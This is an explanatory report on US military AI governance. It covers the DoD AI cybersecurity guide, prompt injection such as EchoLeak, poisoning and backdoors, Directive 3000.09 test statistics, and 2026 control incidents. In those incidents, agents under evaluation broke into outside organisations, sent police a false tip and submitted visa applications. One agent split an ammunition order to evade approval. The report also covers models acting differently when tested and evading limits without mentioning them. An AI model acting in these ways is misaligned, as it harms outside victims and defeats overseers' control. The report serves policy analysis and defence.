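DoD sets no performance standards for AI systems in the guide and refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for those. Each military organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, within DoD's wider policies. The document is guidance and best practice under existing policy, so teams choose which suggestions are suitable and feasible, but every system still needs an authorisation. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems in operation, though DoD encourages organisations to use it when they update those systems and in their annual reviews.

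This division of work suits conventional software better than language models. DoD says that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance". But how often the assistant obeys hidden instructions is partly a matter of performance and partly one of security, so each office could reasonably expect the other to deal with it. DoD also says that managing the risk requires AI models to be "free of exploitable vulnerabilities". No current language model could meet that standard if it were applied literally.

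DoD's guide does say that performance figures should inform the authorising official's decision, and it requires teams to put the model's test results in the authorisation file. The controls it suggests for models under development include penetration testing, in which a friendly team attacks the system. An official who asks for an injection success rate can therefore expect to get one. But the guide doesn't require anyone to measure that rate, and DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

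Different risk tolerances can also be reasonable. An assistant that summarises public news for a training school doesn't need the same protection as one that feeds a targeting cell. But these differences are a drawback when organisations share systems. The Pentagon encourages reciprocity, in which one organisation reuses another's test evidence to save time. If the school tested only 100 injected documents, the targeting cell would need to notice that before relying on the result.

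The guide is no longer optional for one group of tools. The Department of War's September 2026 instruction allows its components to use AI tools for developing proprietary software only if the tools "were developed with AI cybersecurity requirements as defined in" the guide and have formal approval. But the guide offers a list of controls from which teams select, not a fixed set of requirements, so a supplier could reasonably ask which controls it has to meet.

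The same instruction is stricter about what those tools produce. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that officials must treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and that developers remain accountable for it. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. This approach would also suit the intelligence assistant, since it assumes that the model's output may be wrong and applies the safeguard after the output is produced.

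### How far the CVE catalogue covers model weaknesses

DoD tells teams to scan for flaws listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a numbered list of publicly known software flaws. MITRE runs the catalogue with funding from CISA. A typical entry names a product and its affected versions, so a scanner can compare an organisation's software with the list and report what needs a patch.

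Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and the catalogue covers that part well. For example, an entry added in 2025 describes a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. The flaw let a malicious model file run code on the computer that loaded it, and administrators could remove the flaw by installing a newer version.

The catalogue can also include prompt injection when it leads to a breach in a specific product. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found in 2025 that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw, known as EchoLeak, a CVE number and fixed it on its own servers. The fix closed one route for leaking data but did not make the underlying language model immune to instructions in emails.

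That general susceptibility does not fit the catalogue's format because it affects every current language model to some degree, its severity depends on what the surrounding system allows the model to do, and no safe version exists. The catalogue's rules cover weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so they could in principle include many model weaknesses. But if an entry stated that a certain model follows hidden instructions 1% of the time, an administrator would have nothing to patch. MITRE's companion list of general weakness types, CWE, has a more suitable entry for systems that fail to separate instructions from untrusted text, but that entry describes a type of design error and does not record which products have it.

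A clean scan of the headquarters' assistant would therefore show that its servers have no known unpatched flaws, but not whether the model can withstand injection. DoD describes scanning as only one element of risk management and notes that AI-specific scanning tools don't yet replace infrastructure scanners. An authorising official could still misread the result, because a scan produces a definite list of findings, while an attack test produces a percentage that somebody has to interpret.

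### Data and supply chains

An attacker may find it easier to corrupt the assistant before it reaches the headquarters. DoD warns of poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and commercial products that already contain a backdoor. It wants suppliers to meet the same security standards as the organisation that will use the system, and it asks for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

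In May 2025 the NSA's AI centre published more detailed guidance on data with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, deliberate poisoning and data drift. In one example, developers assemble a large training set from a list of web addresses, some of which later expire. An attacker can buy the expired addresses cheaply and put new content there before the next developer downloads the set.

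The agencies recommended that organisations record where data came from and use cryptographic hashes to detect changes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and altering even one character changes the fingerprint. If the headquarters keeps a hash of every training file, it can detect tampering between collection and training. Hashes can't detect poisoning that happened before a file was first recorded, so the agencies also advised organisations to use trusted sources and check data for anomalies.

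Australia's cyber security agency has led separate work on AI supply chains. That work treats models, software, hardware and outside services as further points of entry. Organisations that train their own models can follow the advice most easily. A headquarters that buys access to a commercial frontier model usually can't inspect the training data, because developers seldom disclose it in full. It can still check its own fine-tuning data and test the finished model, but testers are unlikely to find a backdoor if they don't know which signal activates it.

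### Changes to the framework since 2025

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a successor to the Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. It criticised the "previous" framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, and promised automated, continuous monitoring instead. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported in *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* that the construct replaces the old framework.

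The old framework still exists, however. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Library* of policies still listed both Instruction 8510.01 and the AI guide. ExecutiveGov reported that the Pentagon's cyber test results feed into decisions under the Risk Management Framework, including authorisations to operate. Price (2025), in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, argued that the key to making the construct work was already in NIST's original guidance, which is for organisations to manage risk at three levels: the organisation, the mission and the individual system.

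Continuous monitoring could help with AI, because a model's resistance to attack can change whenever the supplier updates it or attackers find new wordings. An annual review might miss these changes. But none of the construct's ten published principles mentions AI, and a dashboard will show how often injection attacks succeed only if someone keeps running the tests.

In June 2026, President Trump changed the rules that sit above the Pentagon's own by issuing NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). It gives the Committee on National Security Systems four voting members, from the Pentagon, the intelligence community, the Office of Management and Budget and the NSA. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. National security systems must now meet NIST's cybersecurity standards as a minimum unless the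 committee decides otherwise, and the committee's directives bind every agency that owns or operates such a system.

The memorandum also lets the NSA Director issue emergency directives on serious threats or vulnerabilities. If several agencies used the same summary assistant and an attacker found wording that reliably manipulated it, the Director could order all of them to disconnect it, even if local authorising officials had accepted the risk. This authority is not specific to AI, which NSPM-12 mentions only in a cross-reference to NSPM-11's plan for computing power.

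Two of its deadlines could nonetheless affect AI systems considerably. The NSA had until 11 August 2026 to propose new standards for reporting incidents, including thresholds for when agencies must report, and the committee then has 60 days to adopt them as appropriate. If the threshold were confirmed loss of data, agencies would not have to report an injection that only removed a port from a summary. The committee also had until 10 September to review all its existing instructions, including CNSSI 1253, from which the Pentagon's AI guide takes its controls. After completing the review, it has another 90 days to withdraw or revise the instructions it identifies.

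The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a more specific, department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model tampering, model theft, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. Congress also ordered a security framework for contractors that supply AI to the military, and the Pentagon must add it to its procurement rules. The Department of War's software instruction of September 2026 does not list the new policy among its references and still relies on the 2025 guide.

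## Testing military AI for failure without an attacker

The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide leaves a model's performance to other offices, so an authorising official can approve a system that is well protected but often wrong. The main performance rules for weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). For other AI, such as the brigade's logistics agent, the department relies largely on looser guidelines that it calls Responsible AI.

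### What the weapons directive counts as a failure

An army might want a drone that flies to a marked area, finds enemy tanks and attacks them. The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It classes the drone as autonomous if the drone chooses the tanks itself once someone has activated it, and as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the tanks on a screen and the drone only steers itself towards them.

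It aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A failure is any loss of intended function, or any inability to perform as intended or designed. The Department of Defense lists causes including coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, enemy cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

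Under this definition, a drone that mistakes a snow-covered tractor for a tank has failed, even if nobody interfered and every component worked. The definition covers much more than confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also lets investigators determine whether the rule applies without first finding the cause.

The department explains that "minimising" unintended engagements means reducing them to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, since a weapon that never fires would have none. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to decide what level is acceptable, and the directive gives no figure.

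Every system that the directive covers must go through realistic testing, however the military buys it. Testers must check that the system works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and they must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". For AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. Changes made after the first operational tests must be tested too, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. The organisation that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

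A separate requirement limits the harm from failures that the tests miss. The weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. If the drone strays outside its marked area, it should not attack there, even if its software identifies a tank with very high confidence.

### What 300 clean trials can show

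The department wants testing to provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. Suppose testers fly the drone in 300 independent trials and it never attacks the wrong object. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

The earlier estimate of 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The 300 trials are consistent with a perfect drone, but also with one that would make 20 unintended attacks in 2,000 trials. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an unintended attack. Few programmes could afford to fly that many, and simulated trials can replace them only if the simulator's failures resemble real ones.

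A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers then retrained the model to remove that failure, the earlier trials would, strictly speaking, have tested a different model, and the count would have to start again.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers ran each of ten scenarios 30 times, they would have 300 results but might learn little more than they would from ten independent trials. In the extreme case, where the scenario alone determines whether the drone fails, the upper bound is about 26%.

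Even a correct bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong object in 20% of snowy scenes and never in clear ones, and that 1% of the test scenes have snow. Its failure rate on the test range is 0.2%, so it has a 55% chance of passing all 300 trials. If the army then sends it to a front where 30% of scenes have snow, the failure rate rises to 6%, six times the bound the testers calculated.

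The directive requires realistic tests and later monitoring, which address this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody can draw a random sample of future battles and the enemy chooses some of the conditions. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that human control of a military AI system depends on a robust understanding of its operating boundaries. By that standard, a commander needs to know both the 1% bound and that it came from clear weather.

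The bound also fails if a system behaves differently because it is under test, and more trials do not help if the system detects all of them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers programmed this, but a trained model could acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it, by responding to features that test scenes share and real ones lack. For a program that only classifies images, this is mostly another case of conditions differing between testing and use. It is a bigger concern for agents built on language models, because developers have reported that some recent models write during evaluations that they seem to be in a test.

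### Senior review and human judgement

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well as tests. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. These three must verify, among other things, that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement, that a legal review is complete, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the data the weapon receives.

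Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks by striking objects rather than people
- similar weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

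They still have to pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing section. A weapon that skipped the review would therefore need the same test evidence, though the three officials would not have to examine that evidence before the weapon went into use.

The directive doesn't ban any class of autonomous weapon. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review based on their intended use, so a drone that could choose its own targets needs no senior review if the military intends never to use that mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but its operators make the final decision to attack. Commanders would need approval before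 using such a drone autonomously, unless another exemption applied.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This rule is sensible for a new missile guidance system but harder to apply to a model that engineers retrain every month. A small change to the training data can alter the model's behaviour in a few situations and leave it the same in most others, so someone has to decide when such changes are substantial enough to require a new review.

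The directive's most quoted standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while officers planning a strike may have days. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack.

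That flexibility is useful, but whether a review takes place at all can depend on how vague definitions are read. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones are allowed to hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected. If they are, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. If they are now choosing targets themselves, the weapon probably needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

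### The 2026 update and Congress

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. As of early December, the 2023 text appeared to be the latest public version, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon had changed it.

A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September gives some idea of his priorities, though it covers only weapons and sensors for stopping drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Where tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials must grant interim approval while staff complete the paperwork. Hegseth also told the services to reuse one another's test results. This saves time, but a problem like the drone's with snow could spread from one service to the next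 if nobody compares the conditions.

Some members of Congress worried about the update before it was due. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June, though one senator's letter cannot compel a reply (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from an AI system's targeting recommendations. He also asked whether adversaries were seeking to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to foreign bases, and how the department would balance speed against that kind of manipulation. His other questions covered safeguards for civilians in host countries, briefings for allies, and the staff available to prevent and respond to civilian harm.

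The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could not remove it by revising the directive. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

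Two of its provisions concern testing. The first would create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers elsewhere could then learn of a case in which the drone locks on to a tractor and an operator stops it. The second would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. However, the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

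These provisions had apparently not become law by early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional support for a new autonomous warfare command as uncertain, which suggests that Congress had not settled the final bill. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted in October that the House version lacked the Senate committee's proposal for a similar command, so the committee's backing does not guarantee that a provision will reach the final bill.

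The sponsors may get another chance. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig expects Jack Reed to chair the Senate committee from January 2027 (*Defense Readout*, 2026). Reed and Senator Chris Coons introduced the bill on which the committee based most of its autonomous weapons text. In September, Reed, Coons and Senator Mark Warner wrote to complain that adopting AI was taking priority over governing it, Military Times reported.

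### The Responsible AI tenets and the GAO review

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A May 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting them into practice, covering governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the Responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. In 2022 the department turned the tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, with 64 lines of effort.

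The tenets apply to all kinds of AI, including systems that the weapons directive leaves out. If the army had applied them well to the brigade's logistics agent, somebody would have been monitoring its forecasts when the unit moved to the Arctic. But the tenets are weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led a review of the programme for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told NPR that they came in a memo and "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Weapons are a partial exception, because Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in them to be consistent with both the ethical principles and the 2022 plan.

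GAO published its findings on 14 October 2026 as report GAO-27-107837. Officials reported that the Pentagon had 378 AI projects as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors surveyed ten Pentagon components, such as military services and defence agencies, about one project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

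| Question | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Had their office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four reported that they did not |
| Would someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

KJZZ and EconoTimes describe the second result differently. KJZZ reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. EconoTimes reports a stronger statement, that none of the requirements did.

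Every AI system has some operational risk, and a risk assessment is meant to find it. The first row therefore doesn't show that the six projects with identified risks were worse than the other four. The four offices that had identified no risks may have been at an early stage, or they may not have looked hard enough.

The answers on monitoring are the most worrying, because monitoring is how an army discovers that conditions no longer match those in its tests. But a "don't know" reflects only what one official knew, and a colleague may have had a monitoring plan. An official on a new project might also reasonably not have one yet.

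The auditors cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. In a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but this sample was not random, so even that range has no firm basis. The survey does show that some projects had gaps in 2025. It also found some good practice, since nine of the ten components had established or begun to establish oversight bodies. The officials answered before Hegseth issued his January 2026 strategy, which called for an "AI-first" force, so the survey does not capture the strategy's effect.

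The findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, four years after the plan came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. Military Times reported that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that during this gap officials in four components had problems that collaboration could have eased. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on the blog Bot Mutiny, adds that the Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools on classified systems and that the Air Force found suppliers' proprietary models opaque.

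The auditors recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the shortage of staff. The department agreed. It had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared.

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth answered this kind of criticism by saying that moving too slowly would do more harm to national security than "imperfect alignment". He may be right in particular cases, such as a base under daily drone attack with no working defence. But the department can't estimate the harm from imperfect alignment, and so can't compare the two risks, unless it counts failures after deployment. The GAO report also describes Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops will use a system sooner if they have reason to trust it.

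### Whether agents bring new kinds of failure

The directive and the tenets predate the spread of AI agents built on language models. Sahoo (2026) argues in *The Controllability Trap* that such agents can fail in six ways that current military rules provide no way to detect, measure or correct. These agents interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans, use tools and work for long periods, sometimes with other agents. Each of these abilities creates a way for people to lose control.

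The directive's text covers more of this than Sahoo allows.

| Sahoo's failure | What happens | Closest provision in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend | Attacks must be consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before | Operators need clear procedures for deactivating functions |
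| Belief resistance | The agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's judgement | Operators of supervised weapons must be able to intervene and stop an attack |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small, permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Attacks must stay within limits of time and area |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date | The interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status |
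| Cascade severance | One agent's odd behaviour sets off reactions in others until operators lose control of the group | Tests must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour |

The rules for weapons do contain some mechanisms, so the claim that they do not measure these failures holds up better than the claim that they have no mechanisms at all. Suppose an operator tells an armed drone to stop searching a village, and the drone only cuts the time it spends there by 40%. Its off switch works and its display is accurate, so it might satisfy every provision in the table. The directive does not specifically require anyone to test whether a correction short of shutdown has its full effect.

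Sahoo proposes to measure this with the Correction Impact Ratio, which divides the actual change in behaviour by the intended change. The drone over the village would score 0.4. Five other measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, cover the remaining failures. The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six. If it falls below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they switch to a safe behaviour their developers set in advance.

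An invented mission shows how the score would work. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of them conclude that a valuable target is nearby. The commander tells them to ignore it. Two comply, but the third moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which triggers the restrictions. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs, and the mission is back to normal 45 minutes after it began. A faulty sensor could have misled the drones in the same way without any enemy.

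Sahoo attributes the fall to 0.58 to the drone's partial obedience, but the 0.58 comes from the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's. After scaling, the measure for corrections was 0.67, above its alert level of 0.6. If the gap in beliefs had been small, the partly ignored order would have led to closer monitoring but no restrictions. The overall score is also just the lowest of six measures, so it cannot show that two problems together are worse than one, although the paper presents this as a strength of the method.

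The scenario is illustrative, and no test data support its thresholds. Calculating the score requires measuring how far an agent's understanding of an order differs from what the operator meant, which would be hard in combat. The measure of beliefs also depends on agents reporting their own confidence accurately.

The simpler parts of the proposal could be useful without the combined score. Testers could give an agent 300 corrections in varied scenarios and count how often it complied only in part. The rule of three would then apply to the result. Sahoo also suggests that, during real missions, operators issue small, harmless corrections that the agent cannot distinguish from routine commands. This would help with systems that recognise when they are being tested.

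The directive's scope leaves a larger gap. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so it would not apply to the surveillance drones in the invented mission if they carried no weapons. If an officer relied on their false report to choose a target for a guided missile, the directive would require realistic tests of the missile, which is semi-autonomous, but not of the agents whose report led to the strike. Just Security finds it similarly unclear where agents that propose courses of action to commanders fit in the Pentagon's categories. Gallego's question about targeting recommendations concerns the same gap, which the Pentagon could close by widening the directive's scope or by setting equivalent tests for AI that advises on targets.

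## Incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions

In 2026 several AI companies found that testing AI agents could itself cause harm, after agents under evaluation broke into outside organisations or sent them false information. US agencies responded in October with guidance on a new category of incident, in which an agent departs from its instructions with no attacker involved.

### The 2026 incidents

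Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

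On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

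The victims also included Services Australia, the government agency that runs the online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. TechRadar reports no harm to patients, but notes that organisations typically keep security logs for only 90 days. A victim with that policy would have had six days left to save its earliest evidence.

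Other cases took as long to become known. Google needed about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August to the US State Department, which processed none of them.

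Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases, of which roughly half reached an outside party. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, puts the real number above 80, based on a personal tally.

### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, defines a new category called a control incident. This is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach limits their operator imposed, either to define the task or to keep people in control. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The limits can be explicit or implied, and the breach need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident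 but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as with the July break-in, which was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery without authority, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits the definition even though it involved no break-in.

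The logistics agent that split an ammunition order into nine to avoid an officer's approval also meets this condition, although NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response does not clearly cover it. But the action must also be "significant", and the agencies set no threshold. They ask each organisation to write its own severity criteria and leave a common scoring system to future work. One brigade might therefore record the nine orders as an incident while another dismisses them as a purchasing irregularity.

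The NSA's press release (NSA, 2026) describes the category differently from the joint document, referring to significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. This description would cover an agent that obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction, a case the joint definition excludes. It might not cover an agent that switched off a monitor inside a sealed test environment, although that agent would meet the joint definition. The joint document is the safer guide because it explains what it leaves out and why.

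### Four cases

| Case | Control incident? | Which other rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test attacks an outside company unprompted | Yes | Cybersecurity incident rules, for the victim |
| A web page carries a hidden instruction, and an agent obeys it and sends out files | No, because the agencies treat the action as instructed | Cybersecurity incident rules and defence security controls |
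| A supplier plants a backdoor that makes an agent delete records | No, for the same reason | Cybersecurity incident rules and supply-chain requirements |
| Staff stop an agent just before it breaches a limit | No, but it is a near-miss | Few, unless a security violation was imminent |

The first case resembles the attack on Hugging Face, but even this type can be hard to classify. Suppose a tester tells a model to attack a simulated company, and a configuration error puts a real company in its place. The model has arguably done what its operator directed. But the agencies count an agent's exploitation of a misconfiguration as a possible control incident, even when human error caused it. It may help to ask whether the agent went beyond the targets in its instructions, or only attacked the target it was given, which was real instead of simulated.

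The definition is also difficult to apply to groups of agents. If one agent proposes an attack and hundreds join in, the followers have been directed by another agent, not by their operator. If an investigator counted the first agent as an adversary, all the followers would count as instructed, and the category would exclude most of the attack. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so it makes more sense to judge the group as a whole.

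Prompt injection, the second case, falls outside the definition because an adversary supplied the instruction. Existing law covers it fairly well in government. A federal statute defines an incident as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. Civilian agencies must notify CISA of such incidents, including those on systems that contractors run, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. For national security systems, the thresholds depend on reporting standards that NSPM-12 required the NSA to propose. The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide should have led the system's owners to plan for the attack.

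The part of the statute about policies does not mention an attacker, so if a civilian agency's own agent broke a security policy with no outside help, the event could already be a reportable cybersecurity incident. The law therefore does not separate source from target as clearly as the contrast between them suggests. A spending limit is probably not a security policy, though, so the split orders would still not be reportable.

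The agencies similarly exclude models that someone backdoored intentionally, although the attack may come months before the damage. A harmful response to a trigger that a model picked up by accident in training could still count as uninstructed. For deliberate backdoors in military AI, the most relevant rule is the security framework that Congress ordered for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the framework must address poisoned data and deliberate tampering, including hidden weaknesses that enter through the supply chain. These requirements aim to keep backdoors out, but once a backdoor has deleted records, the ordinary rules for cybersecurity incidents apply.

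An event may be a full control incident even if someone stops the agent before it does harm. If the logistics agent has sent its nine orders and an officer cancels them before delivery, the event may qualify because the agent has already evaded the approval rule. If a monitor blocks the orders before the agent submits them, the event is a near-miss. The distinction depends on whether a control failed, so an organisation that counts only harmful events will under-report control incidents.

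Both exclusions also depend on the cause, which investigators seldom know at the start. Causes can also be mixed. An injected instruction might tell an agent to divert a convoy, and the agent might then delete its records to complete the task, even though the attacker never asked it to. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the deletion could still count as one. An organisation would do best to follow the control-incident procedure until the evidence points to an attacker.

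### The five stages

The ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of this is standard computer security, and the agencies build openly on NIST's existing guidance. The practices differ from standard security where they do because the intruder may be the organisation's own product and may be good at hacking.

To prepare, an organisation should give an agent only the access its task needs and define the task's limits in writing. It should restrict the agent's network connections to an approved list and assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in the setup. Senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a training run or test begins. The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls. They advise using AI only where an out-of-scope action could not damage critical systems, because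 an AI tester might also act outside its instructions.

A National Law Review article by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green lists four layers to monitor for such incidents: the model, the software that gives it tools, the computer it runs on and the network. The agent should have no access to the monitors, and staff should treat the text it produces as a possible attack on any program that reads it. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its boundaries.

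When an agent acts outside its instructions, the organisation should shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and revoke any passwords or keys they obtained. It should keep the model, its logs and records of the actions that its controls rejected. The agencies want people to verify the main facts, and any AI that helps with the investigation to come from a different model family, because a model from the same family might share the fault.

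Recovery includes replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. Incidents during training pose an unusual problem because training continues to shape the model. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions evading a limit, the model may learn to keep evading the limit without mentioning it. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

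At the reporting stage, the organisation should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including the owners of systems it only passed through to reach another target. It must meet any legal duties to report. Beyond those, the agencies ask it to share control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA, and to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage. It should also publish details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

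### The allied guidance of May 2026

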